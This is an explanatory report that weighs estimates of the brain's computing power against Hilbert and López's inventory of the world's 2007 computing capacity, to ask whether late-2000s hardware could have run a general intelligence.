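# Whether the Computing Hardware of the Late 2000s Was Enough to Run a General Intelligence

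## What would count as enough hardware for a general intelligence?

A general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks a person can do. Nobody had built one in the late 2000s, but that doesn't settle whether the computers of those years could have run one with the right program. AI researchers had argued over versions of this question decades earlier. The usual approach is to compare computers with the human brain, the only thing that certainly does all those tasks. Estimates of the computation needed to match or simulate a brain range from about 10^13 to about 10^25 operations per second, which is wide enough to support almost any answer. Much of the spread exists because people mean different things by "enough".

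### Why people asked

In the early 1970s John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held that existing computers were already sufficient. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom McCarthy had advised, recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy joked that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs, about "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins" worth. Moravec came to disagree while trying to make a mainframe computer see in stereo. The machine was far too slow for that one job, let alone everything else a nervous system does. He spent much of the next three decades estimating how much computing the whole brain's work would take and when machines would have it. By 1998, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he expected cheap machines to have enough computing power in the 2020s. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, published similar forecasts.

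Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out an argument that human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060. Its premises are that hardware will keep improving exponentially, making processing power beyond that of a brain cheap within several decades, and that somebody would probably write the software within about two decades of that power becoming cheap. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about the same talk, Sandberg (2010) observed that critics mostly attack the software premise, because having a fast computer doesn't mean anybody knows how to program it. He conceded much of their point, since hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without anything like a proportional improvement in machine intelligence.

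A hardware overhang usually means that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. *Hardware overhang*, a reference page by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, gives this definition. Many copies of the first such system would then soon follow. If the software instead comes early, while hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while. Sandberg drew from this the slightly perverse conclusion that somebody who thinks the software is hard should expect AI to come late and then change things very abruptly, because hardware will have been accumulating in the meantime.

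The claim that the overhang already existed dates from the late 2000s. In December 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *Hard Takeoff* that "our computing hardware has run so far ahead of AI theory" that nobody knew how to use it for thinking. He meant serial speed, or how fast a machine can take one step after another. A processor of the day ran through two billion cycles a second, while a busy neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. He suspected that a midsize cluster of computers, correctly programmed, could do high-grade thinking much faster than a person. He did not support this suspicion with an estimate of the brain's total computation.

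The years 2007 to 2009 are a good period for testing such claims against real machines. Hilbert and López (2012) explain in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* that 2007 was the last year for which they could get reliable global statistics. Moravec predicted in 1998 that the biggest supercomputers "a decade hence", or about 2008, would be more than powerful enough to mimic a human mind.

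### Counting computation

The literature commonly uses two measures of computer speed. Instructions per second (IPS) counts the basic steps a processor takes through a program, such as fetching a number from memory, adding or comparing two numbers, or jumping to another part of the program. One MIPS is a million instructions per second. FLOP/s counts only arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. One such operation is a FLOP, so FLOP measures a total amount of work, while FLOP/s measures a rate.

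IPS and FLOP/s don't convert cleanly into each other. Many instructions involve no arithmetic, while some processors complete several floating-point operations in a single instruction. Instructions also take different amounts of time, so a machine's IPS depends on the program it is running, and peak ratings often come from artificial instruction sequences that run faster than real programs can. Hilbert and López, whose inventory is the main source for the world's computing capacity in 2007, measured capacity in MIPS on a standard test program called Dhrystone. Where supercomputers and graphics chips were rated in FLOP/s, they converted the ratings to MIPS. They say they chose MIPS because statistics in that unit were available for the 1980s and 1990s, and they claim no theoretical advantage for it.

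People often treat one instruction and one FLOP as about the same amount of work. This simplification could easily be wrong by a factor of several in either direction, but estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of up to a trillion, so the error rarely changes the answer.

The number 10^15 is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. Each step up in the exponent is another factor of ten (an "order of magnitude"), so 10^17 is a hundred times 10^15. Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, so Moravec's figure for the brain, 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), is 10^8 times 10^6, or 10^14 instructions per second. Dividing means subtracting the exponents. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, puts the Fugaku supercomputer at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and a single V100 graphics chip at up to 10^14,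 so on paper Fugaku matches about 4,000 of those chips.

A program needs enough memory as well as speed, and data must move in and out of memory quickly enough that the processor doesn't sit idle. Moravec noticed that from the earliest electronic computers onwards, machines tended to have about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. Operations per second are therefore a fair first guide to a machine's overall capacity, but a computer could be fast enough and still have too little memory or move data too slowly.

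### What the brain comparison can establish

The brain contains roughly 10^11 neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. A spike travels along a fibre that branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. A brain has something like 10^14 to 10^15 of them. When a spike reaches a synapse, it can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire its own spike. Experience changes the synapses, and this is a large part of how the brain learns.

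None of that is floating-point arithmetic, so to get a figure in FLOP/s, someone has to decide how much arithmetic would stand in for it. Carlsmith, who studied the matter for the funder Open Philanthropy, explains what such a figure means with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. If there is already a bridge there made of 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough. A better design might need far fewer, but studying one old bridge won't tell you how few.

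You can try to work out how many bricks would do what a steel bridge does, but asking for *the* number of bricks "equivalent" to the bridge is hardly a well-formed question. Carlsmith thinks the same of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain", which he says could mean several different things, each with its own problems. Anyone who says that a stock of computers amounts to so many brains has divided the hardware's computing capacity by one estimate of the brain's computation, and the result means little unless they name the estimate.

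This makes the comparison lopsided. If the estimate is sound and the machines of 2007 exceeded it, then they had enough raw speed for some program that does what a brain does. If the machines fell short, very little follows, since a better program might have needed less. Chess gives some idea of how much less. In 1997 it took a purpose-built IBM supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a modern chess program, Stockfish, plays at the same level on an ordinary PC processor from 1994. The PC was already on sale when Deep Blue won, and what it lacked was the program. (Chess is a narrow game with clear rules, and nobody has shown that general intelligence would compress as well.)

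The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* argues that people use "overhang" in several senses and that the most popular one, that sufficient hardware for human-level AI already exists, isn't useful. The poster explains in the replies that arbitrarily good methods could train such a system on very little hardware, so a statement about hardware means nothing until one says how good the methods are. The objection is right, but the brain comparison partly answers it by fixing the quality of the methods at a level known to exist, the one evolution reached. The comparison doesn't show whether people were anywhere near finding a program that good, or that a computer matching the brain's count of operations would match its intelligence. In Scientific American's *Down in the Data Dumps*, Martin Hilbert compared computer instructions with nerve impulses and immediately added that he did not mean a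 computer with that many instructions is as smart as a brain.

### Doing the brain's job, or copying its parts

An estimate of the computation needed to imitate neurons may be far higher than the computation needed to do the neurons' work. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, explains why with the example of multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The processor can multiply them directly, or it can simulate a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, that multiplies them. The simulation gives the same answer but is orders of magnitude slower.

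His second example is the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that generally ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who set out to imitate it exactly in software struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, whose clock was a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s people happily played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using imitations that were less exact and needed occasional patches. The clock speed needed to imitate the console could therefore be eight times its own or a thousand times, depending on how exact the copy has to be.

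Every estimate of the hardware needed to match the brain involves the same choice about how closely to copy it. At one end is whole brain emulation, a computer model that copies a particular brain's structure closely enough to behave as that brain does. At the other end is a program that can do what a person can do, however it works. Moravec's estimate is near that end. It comes to about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he said was probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed very efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of thousands of neurons at a time.

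Some hardware estimates are based on the brain but don't assume copying it in full, which causes confusion. Carlsmith's mechanistic method counts what cells and synapses do, but includes only as much biological detail as the brain's performance on tasks requires. His functional method starts from a program that already does the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales up. Both methods estimate how much computing power would be enough to do what a brain can do, rather than to duplicate a particular person's brain. A machine too small for an emulation might still be big enough for a general intelligence.

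### Running and training

Running a system means using the finished program. Training is the process that produces it, and it usually takes far more computation, because the system has to run again and again while its settings change. According to Carlsmith, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games. Playing one more game after training takes very little computation in comparison.

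In 1998, Moravec imagined large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, doing the learning once and passing the result to robots with modest processors. This would be possible because robots, unlike animals, can copy what they have learned. If so, hardware that can run a mind may arrive years before hardware that can create one.

The hardware requirements for running and training a system are also calculated differently. Running speed depends on operations per second, and with too few the system thinks more slowly than a person, which may or may not matter. Training requires a total number of operations, so a slower machine can, within limits, do the same training by running longer. A machine that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s for a year performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, and a machine a tenth as fast needs ten years to do the same.

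Software may not have been the only thing missing. McCarthy was waiting for theoretical insights that would let somebody write the program. But Carlsmith points out that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. If general intelligence comes only through training, then a world with enough hardware to run it but no program may lack the hardware to train it.

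### Whose hardware?

"The computers of 2007" could mean one desktop PC, the largest single machine, or all the general-purpose computers on Earth, which together could carry out about 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second. An answer that is right for one of these can be badly wrong for another.

Moravec's own dates show how much the choice of machine matters. In 1998 he put the largest supercomputers within a factor of a hundred of a human mind, but he expected humanlike machines only when a $1,000 computer was powerful enough, decades later. He thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to produce one artificial person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Grace (2015) quotes him in 2009 rating a home computer at about 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of his figure for the brain, with 20 or 30 years still to go. So by his reckoning supercomputers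 would match the brain in about 2008, when home computers were still far short of it. In Hanson and Moravec's published exchange (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asks him whether progress depends on the median researcher's computer or on the largest amount of computing available to any AI researcher.

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) counts hardware as human-level only when it performs as many computations as a brain for no more than it costs to run a brain, and gives a 30% chance that such hardware already existed. That is a sensible test of when machines would start to replace workers, but it is too strict a test of whether a general intelligence could have existed in 2008, since one very expensive machine would have been enough.

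The world total is too generous a measure for the same purpose. It adds up machines that belonged to hundreds of millions of owners, most of them joined by slow connections or by none, and a program whose parts must communicate constantly can't simply spread across them. *Taboo "compute overhang"* proposes leaving the global supply out of forecasts and asking how much hardware a laboratory uses, or could use if it wanted. That seems right for running a first system. The world total matters again once the program exists and fits on a single machine, because it then limits how many copies could be running soon afterwards.

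## How much computing hardware existed in the late 2000s?

The world's general-purpose computers could have carried out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007 if every machine had run at full speed. Application-specific chips, which do particular jobs such as drawing a screen or controlling a microwave oven, raise the total to about 2 × 10^20. Both figures come from Hilbert and López's inventory of the years 1986 to 2007. How useful the figures are depends on what the two researchers counted as a computer and how they rated its speed.

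### How Hilbert and López counted

Hilbert and López estimated how many devices of each type existed, multiplied that number by the performance of a single device, and added up the results. They covered six families of general-purpose machines: personal computers (including laptops), videogame consoles, mobile phones and handheld organisers, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, and pocket calculators. A device counts as general-purpose if its user decides what it computes.

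Hilbert and López's paper, first published in *Science* in February 2011, gives 3.4 billion mobile phones in 2007 and a combined capacity of 3.7 × 10^11 MIPS for phones and organisers, or about 110 MIPS per phone (text copied to a mailing list about computer clusters in Leitl, 2011, *IBM's Watson on Jeopardy tonight*). That is about 1% of the 10,000 MIPS at which Moravec rated a home computer in 2009, but there were so many phones that together they had about twice the capacity of all the world's servers and mainframes.

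Computers last for years, so the machines in use in 2007 included many older, slower ones. Hilbert and López therefore estimated each year's stock by adding up purchases over time, counting each machine at the performance of the year it was bought. They drew on about 300 sources for computation alone, including the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers and published histories of computer speeds.

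They interpolated missing figures for some years along a straight line or an exponential curve, and looked for a reasonable middle value where sources contradicted each other. Where they had no data for a country, they used broad profiles, at least one for the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and one for the rest of the world. They present the results as approximations that other people could improve. In *Science* they add that their estimates for computation are less well founded than those for storage and communication, because there is no generally accepted theory of how to measure a computer's performance.

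The inventory stops at 2007, so its figures are low for the end of the decade. If total general-purpose computing capacity kept growing at the rate of the previous two decades, it would have more than doubled by 2009.

### Which machines held the capacity

Hilbert and López give two breakdowns of the general-purpose total for 2007. Installed capacity is what the machines could do if they ran at full speed all day, while effective gross capacity counts only the hours in which people reported using them. The instruction rates in the table are calculated from the installed shares.

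| Type of machine | Share of installed capacity | Instructions per second | Share of effective gross capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 66% | 4.2 × 10^18 | 52% |
| Videogame consoles | 25% | 1.6 × 10^18 | 20% |
| Mobile phones and organisers | 6% | 3.7 × 10^17 | 13% |
| Servers and mainframes | 3% | 1.9 × 10^17 | 11% |
| Supercomputers | 0.3% | 1.9 × 10^16 | 4% |
| Pocket calculators | 0.03% | 1.9 × 10^15 | 0% |

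Most of the world's computing power was therefore in homes and offices, in machines that people had bought for typing, browsing and games. The game consoles were serious computers, and according to the *Science* paper, researchers occasionally wired them together as a substitute for a supercomputer.

Supercomputers made up 0.3% of installed capacity, although some accounts give 0.03%. One of these is a set of research notes, not independently vetted, that Vipul Naik compiled in 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Naik swaps the shares of supercomputers and calculators, giving calculators 0.3%. The order in which Hilbert and López list the devices favours 0.3% for supercomputers, and arithmetic confirms it. Over the two decades, effective capacity was 6% to 9% of installed capacity. Supercomputers supplied 4% of effective capacity in 2007, which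 is 0.24% to 0.36% of installed capacity. They can't have done more work than they had the capacity for, so 0.03% is impossible. A share of 0.3% fits and suggests that supercomputers ran more or less around the clock.

### Installed capacity and actual use

Naik also read the headline figure of 6.4 × 10^18 differently, as the average number of computations that the world's general-purpose machines actually performed each second. If he were right, the figure would understate the machines' capacity by a factor of ten or more, because most of them sat idle for most of the day.

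The misreading is understandable because the abstract in *Science* states that humankind was able to "carry out" that many instructions per second, which could describe either what the computers could do or what they did. A USC Annenberg press release, *Ph.D. student calculates how much information is in the world*, went further and reported that the computers "computed" them.

Hilbert and López's papers show that Naik is wrong. In the paper that Leitl copied, they define their measure of computation as "installed (available) capacity" and repeat that the estimates refer to installed hardware. *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity* (López and Hilbert, 2012) uses the phrase "maximum installed capacity". The device figures in the *Science* paper also match installed capacity. Consoles account for 1.6 × 10^12 of the 6.4 × 10^12 MIPS, or 25%, which is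 their share of installed capacity, whereas their share of effective capacity was 20%. So 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second is the most that the general-purpose machines could do, and it already includes any unused capacity.

The mistake helps explain why a later estimate was so high. Naik guessed that in 2014 the world's computers were performing between 10^20 and 10^22 operations per second and could perform a hundred times as many, up to 10^24, if they all ran at full capacity. AI Impacts (2016) calculated that hardware on that scale would cost between 13% and 1,300% of the world's annual output. Naik had started from a figure that already described full capacity, then scaled it up to account for idle machines.

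Applying the usage range of roughly 6% to 9% to the 2007 total gives actual use of about 4 × 10^17 to 6 × 10^17 instructions per second. The range covers all general-purpose machines, although Naik attributes it to personal computers alone. For PCs, the two breakdowns imply about 5% to 7%, or between one and two hours a day. Servers ran for about a third of the time, and Hilbert and López note that this agrees with a separate, more detailed inventory of company servers.

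Even these figures overstate the work done, because they count the time a person spends using a machine, not the time its processor is busy. Somebody reading an email counts as using a computer, though the processor is doing almost nothing. Hilbert and López had no statistics on how hard processors work during those hours. They warn that this omission overstates the contribution of devices that spend much of their time waiting, such as phones, relative to that of supercomputers. Naik cites a much lower estimate by Kurzweil, that people use between 0.1% and 1% of the capacity of their home computers. The two estimates are compatible if a home computer's processor is mostly idle even while the computer is in use.

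Installed capacity is the better measure of whether the hardware was sufficient, since idle computers could have been put to use. Folding@home, for example, uses idle time on volunteers' computers to run biological simulations. It had reached about 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s by the time Naik wrote in 2014, roughly half the speed of that year's fastest supercomputer. But its work splits into pieces that separate computers can do independently. Running all installed computers at full speed would also have taken far more electricity.

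### Graphics chips and the larger total

The inventory's larger total is 1.96 × 10^20 instructions per second (196 exa-IPS). General-purpose machines supplied about 3% of it, down from 41% in 1986. The rest came from three groups of application-specific hardware that Hilbert and López selected for the inventory. Digital signal processors convert between analogue and digital signals in devices such as modems, cameras and CD players. Microcontrollers run appliances and parts of cars. Graphics processing units (GPUs) compute the images shown on screens.

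GPUs account for nearly all of the larger total. In the *Science* paper, they make up 97% of the application-specific capacity for 2007, or about 1.8 × 10^20 instructions per second. Signal processors and microcontrollers together add roughly 6 × 10^18, close to the capacity of all the general-purpose machines.

The general-purpose share is small mainly because of how GPUs work. An ordinary processor follows one complicated sequence of instructions quickly, while a GPU performs a great many simple operations at once. This suits graphics, where the same calculation has to be done for millions of points on a screen. A GPU is therefore rated at a very high number of operations, but it reaches that rating only on work that can be divided up in the same way.

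Hilbert and López call their application-specific inventory the least complete part of the study. Their definition is so broad that a full count would be endless; it includes even a roulette wheel, as a special-purpose random number generator. They counted three large groups, which was enough to show that application-specific capacity exceeded general-purpose capacity. Their figure leaves out many simpler chips, but those chips would not help run an AI.

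It is harder to decide whether to count GPUs as usable hardware, and the answer changes the total by a factor of thirty. Naik treats application-specific computing as chips that can't be repurposed, so that existing ones "don't help that much with new tasks". That is fair for the controller in a microwave oven, but it fits GPUs badly, and they account for almost all application-specific computing. Hilbert and López note that a GPU's parallel structure makes it better than an ordinary processor for a range of complex algorithms, and modern AI runs largely on the descendants of these chips. In 2007, however, most GPUs were in PCs whose owners wanted them for games or just for a working display.

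It seems reasonable to use 6.4 × 10^18 as the main figure for hardware that could run any program, and 2 × 10^20 as a generous figure that assumes somebody could have used all the graphics chips.

### Single machines

A home computer at Moravec's rating of 10,000 MIPS could execute 10^10 instructions per second. The inventory's capacity for personal computers equals that of about 420 million such machines. The actual number of PCs would have been higher, because many of those in use in 2007 were older and slower than a home computer of 2009.

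The fastest computer in the world from 2004 to 2008 was BlueGene/L, which IBM built for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to the blogger dynomight, it cost $290 million and could do 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s when new. IBM expanded it to 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s by November 2005, and the laboratory later had a machine twice as fast, at about 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

If one instruction counts as one FLOP, BlueGene/L at its largest had the capacity of about 56,000 home computers. The world's general-purpose machines together had more than 11,000 times the capacity of BlueGene/L. All the supercomputers in the inventory add up to only about 34 machines of that size, which suggests how few very large computers existed.

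Supercomputers were also an expensive way to buy computing speed. If BlueGene/L's $290 million price covered only the machine as it stood in November 2005, each billion FLOP/s cost about $1,000. If it also covered the later doubling of the machine's speed, the cost was about $500. AI Impacts estimates that the cheapest hardware available in April 2015, GPUs, cost around $3 per billion FLOP/s. These prices aren't quite comparable, because a supercomputer's price includes the connections that let its processors work together on one problem, and a GPU's does not.

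### Memory and connections

The inventory has no figure for the world's working memory. Hilbert and López excluded it from storage because it assists the processor, and they assumed that a computer's MIPS rating already reflected it. This sensibly avoids double counting when comparing the growth of computing with the growth of storage.

Slower storage was plentiful. The *Science* paper puts the hardware capacity of the world's digital storage devices in 2007 at 363 exabytes, or about 3.6 × 10^20 bytes, mostly on hard disks, DVDs, CDs and tape. That is more than 50 bytes for each instruction per second of general-purpose computing capacity, far above the one byte that Moravec found typical of computers. There was room to store a very large program and its data, but fetching data from a disk takes much longer than fetching it from working memory.

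Communication between machines was much scarcer than computing power. In the paper that Leitl copied, Hilbert and López estimate that two-way networks carried 65 exabytes in 2007, counted after compression, an average of about 2 × 10^12 bytes per second. Together, the general-purpose computers on those networks could execute roughly three million instructions for every byte the networks carried.

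The internet also had little spare capacity. Users could share its main lines because the average subscriber used the full bandwidth for only about nine minutes a day. If every subscription had run at its promised speed all day, the world would have needed a network able to carry 13.6 zettabytes a year. Hilbert and López cite estimates of about 68 exabytes a year for the existing main lines, or half a percent of that. These figures leave out private and local networks, so they apply to PCs scattered around the world and not to a cluster inside one building.

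### How far to trust the totals

Hilbert and López acknowledge that MIPS ratings, including those from the Dhrystone test they used, depend on factors such as processor architecture and how fast a computer moves data in and out, so the measure can favour some designs over others. One alternative was a family of tests called SPEC, but its designers revise it every few years, and scores from successive versions aren't comparable.

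A fixed rating also misses improvements in software. The two researchers point out that a 1 MIPS machine could do things in 2007 that it could not have done in 1986, because programmers had found better algorithms. Correcting for this would require knowing which algorithms the world's computers run and how often, and nobody collects that information. The inventory therefore measures only hardware. This is an advantage here, because the question is what the hardware could have done with a program that nobody had written.

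Converting supercomputer and GPU ratings from FLOP/s to MIPS is a bigger problem, but mainly for the larger total. Supercomputers make up so little of the general-purpose total that a bad conversion would hardly change it. GPUs supply about 94% of the larger total, so if the conversion overstated their speed by a factor of five, the true total would be about 5 × 10^19 instead of 2 × 10^20.

The GPU figure may be too high. By the inventory's figures, the world's GPUs had about 44 times the total capacity of the main processors in its personal computers. Most of those GPUs were in the same computers, so the average PC's GPU would have been dozens of times as powerful as its main processor. That is believable for a good gaming machine, but less so for a cheap office PC with basic built-in graphics, which the count also includes.

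Estimates of total hardware can be checked against spending, without counting devices, because the world can't have more hardware than people paid for. Dividing annual spending by the price of computing, then multiplying by the number of years a machine lasts, gives an estimate of the total. AI Impacts used this method to estimate the world's hardware at the end of 2015. It assumed spending of $300 billion to $1,500 billion a year, a price of $3 per billion FLOP/s and a life of three years. After allowing for errors in both directions, it estimated a total of 7.5 × 10^19 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

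The bottom of that range is below Hilbert and López's larger total for 2007, eight years earlier. AI Impacts thought it unlikely that the world's hardware had shrunk. It judged that the 2007 figure did not appear to conflict with data about the global economy at the time, and so it raised the bottom of its own range to 2 × 10^20. This left it with growth of between nothing and 25% a year since 2007, against more than 60% a year before, and it found so large a change surprising. It allowed that Hilbert and López might have overestimated. (AI Impacts has since marked its 2015 estimate as out of date.)

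The same reasoning can be applied more directly to 2007. At the 2015 price, the larger total of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s would cost about $600 billion, or $200 billion a year if the hardware lasted three years. That is a tiny part of the world economy but a lot compared with the industry's revenue. AI Impacts cites one estimate of $193 billion for global computer hardware revenue in 2009, and another of about $320 billion for both 2007 and 2009. Hardware on that scale would have taken most of this revenue even at prices from eight years later. If computing cost several times as much in 2007, the industry's revenue was too small for the world to have bought that much of it.

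This test is rough, because the $3 price and the GPU ratings may measure speed in different ways, but the general-purpose total passes it easily. At the 2015 price, 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second would cost about $19 billion, while three years of industry revenue at the lower figure is about $580 billion. That revenue would have covered the total even if general-purpose computing in 2007 had cost thirty times as much as the cheapest hardware did in 2015.

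## How much computation would match what a brain can do?

Most estimates of the computation needed to match a brain fall between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. Moravec got 10^14 by comparing a piece of nerve tissue with computer programs that do a similar job. Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted signals passing between neurons and got 10^16 to 10^17. Much of the gap between these estimates comes from the rate at which neurons fire, and the evidence now favours rates far lower than Kurzweil and Bostrom assumed.

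### Moravec's retina argument

Moravec chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because he needed a part of the nervous system whose job programmers could already reproduce. It contains about 100 million neurons, and about a million nerve fibres run from it to the brain. In Moravec's account, each fibre signals how the light in one small patch of the image differs from the light beside it, or from the light a moment before. In robot vision terms, this is a million edge and motion detections per image, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second.

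Robot vision programs of the time took about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so a million detections took 100 million. Repeating them ten times a second took a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

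Moravec could check the lower end of this scale against real robotics programs, which could track a white line with 1 MIPS, follow a road with 100 MIPS, and find objects in clutter with 10,000 MIPS. By his conversion, a 100-MIPS road-following robot matches a housefly with 100,000 neurons, which is not obviously wrong. But he had no programs to compare above 10,000 MIPS, and his figure for the human brain was 10,000 times higher, so he had to extrapolate the rest of the scale.

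The multiplication by 100,000 is open to doubt. By Moravec's own figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion compared with 100 million). Scaling by neurons instead of volume gives 10^12 instructions per second, a hundredth of his estimate. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reports that the computer scientist Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation from the retina in 1989 and got between 10^12 and 10^14.

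Volume may still be the better guide. If a neuron's work depends mostly on its connections, a neuron with thousands of synapses should count for more than a small cell with few, and connections take up space. Dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives most of its signals, fill more than 90% of neuronal tissue. But nobody has shown that a cubic millimetre of retina does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of brain. The retina is also unusual in that signals run through it almost entirely in one direction.

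The starting figure of 1,000 MIPS may also be wrong. Researchers have trained artificial neural networks to predict how individual retinal cells respond to natural images. By Carlsmith's figures, these networks use at least 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, a million output cells would need 10^13 FLOP/s, 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the whole retina. Carlsmith gives this estimate very little weight. A network that predicts when a cell will fire may do far more arithmetic than a program that only has to detect edges and movement.

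Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov. Its specialized chips processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, which is about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked at one-thirtieth efficiency on a task as strange as chess, which would make the comparison consistent with his estimate.

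This check rules out very little, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov used his brain for chess. If the brain did 10^16 operations per second, his efficiency would have been about 1/3,000, which is just as plausible. The check also relies on Deep Blue's speed, but Deep Blue used more computation than chess at that level requires, since Stockfish can play as well on a PC from 1994.

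### Counting signals at synapses

Kurzweil, as quoted by Carlsmith, estimated in 1999 that neurons have an average of a thousand connections each, or 10^14 in all, and that each connection could make 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In his 1998 estimate, Bostrom assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second at each synapse, and 5 bits in each signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations per second.

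Kurzweil also worked from programs, as Moravec had, and got lower figures. In 2005 he cited a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The simulation needed about 10^8 calculations per second for 10^4 neurons, or 10^4 per second for each neuron. That comes to 10^15 calculations per second for a brain of 10^11 neurons. He got 10^14 from programs by Lloyd Watts and colleagues that do the same job as the brain regions that locate sounds. In 2012 he got 10^14 again from a theory of the cortex as a large collection of pattern recognisers.

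Kurzweil's highest figure, 10^19, was an upper estimate for simulating a particular person's brain closely enough to reproduce their personality. He allowed 1,000 calculations for every signal at a synapse. The figure belongs with the estimates for emulation, though people sometimes quote it as his estimate for AI.

### The machines of 2007 on Hall's scale

J. Storrs Hall, an AI writer, put these estimates and the computers of the day on one scale in his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes work on future technologies, published the passage with his comments in 2009. Each rating on Hall's scale is the base-10 logarithm of operations per second. ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, rates 3.7.

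For the brain, Hall added the exponents for up to 10^11 neurons, 10^4 connections per neuron and 10^2 firings per second, and got 17. He lowered this to 16 because the inputs were maximums and a brain isn't always fully active. He named this level after Kurzweil. The Moravec level is 13.5, halfway between the ratings of 13 and 14 that Hall found in Moravec's books. Hall set a third level at 11 because Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, insisted that existing machines were already adequate. That level is the speed of a top-end PC in 2007 and is not based on any measurement of the brain.

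| Machine | Hall's rating | Share of the Moravec level (13.5) | Share of the Kurzweil level (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-end PC | about 11 | 1/300 | 1/100,000 |
| Deep Blue, for chess only | 12.5 | 1/10 | 1/3,000 |
| $30 million IBM Blue Gene | above 14 | more than 3 | more than 1/100 |
| Roadrunner, IBM's planned supercomputer | 15 | about 30 | 1/10 |

Hall favoured the Moravec level. In 2007 he expected machines that fast to cost $1,000 around 2020, but by 2009 he had changed his mind because of graphics cards. About $500 bought a couple of teraflops, or 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so the cards for a Moravec-level machine would have cost around $8,000. He wrote that he would happily try to build an AI on such a home-made supercomputer, at least as far as raw speed was concerned.

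### Carlsmith's count

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his report. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a program to do any cognitive task that a human brain can, such as taking a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, reviewing it as well as an average reviewer would. He assumed that the computer would have enough memory and could move data fast enough to keep its processors busy.

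His mechanistic method depends on the simplifying assumption that a process inside a brain cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduces how each cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones could therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

Carlsmith begins with the signals that arrive at synapses. The calculation multiplies three quantities:

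10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The synapse count comes from the usual textbook figure of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for each of 10^11 neurons. The firing rate is harder to establish, because neurons can fire over 100 times a second but recordings from living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10. Those recordings may also overstate the average, since electrodes tend to pick up the more active cells.

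Carlsmith relies most on the energy that neurons use to fire. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body does.

This undermines the older estimates. At one spike per second, Kurzweil's 10^14 connections carry 10^14 signals a second, the same as Moravec's figure. Bostrom's estimate drops from 2.5 × 10^17 to 2.5 × 10^15. Hall's 10^17, which also assumed 100 firings a second, drops to 10^15. So the people who counted synapses and the people who scaled up from programs disagreed mostly about firing rates, which the synapse counters probably overestimated.

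The basic effect of a spike is to raise or lower the voltage of the receiving cell by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A program can represent this with a single addition, so it may need only one FLOP per spike. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits of precision would be enough. His upper figure of 100 FLOP allows for complications, such as the way the effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, for which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar counts 40 FLOP per spike.

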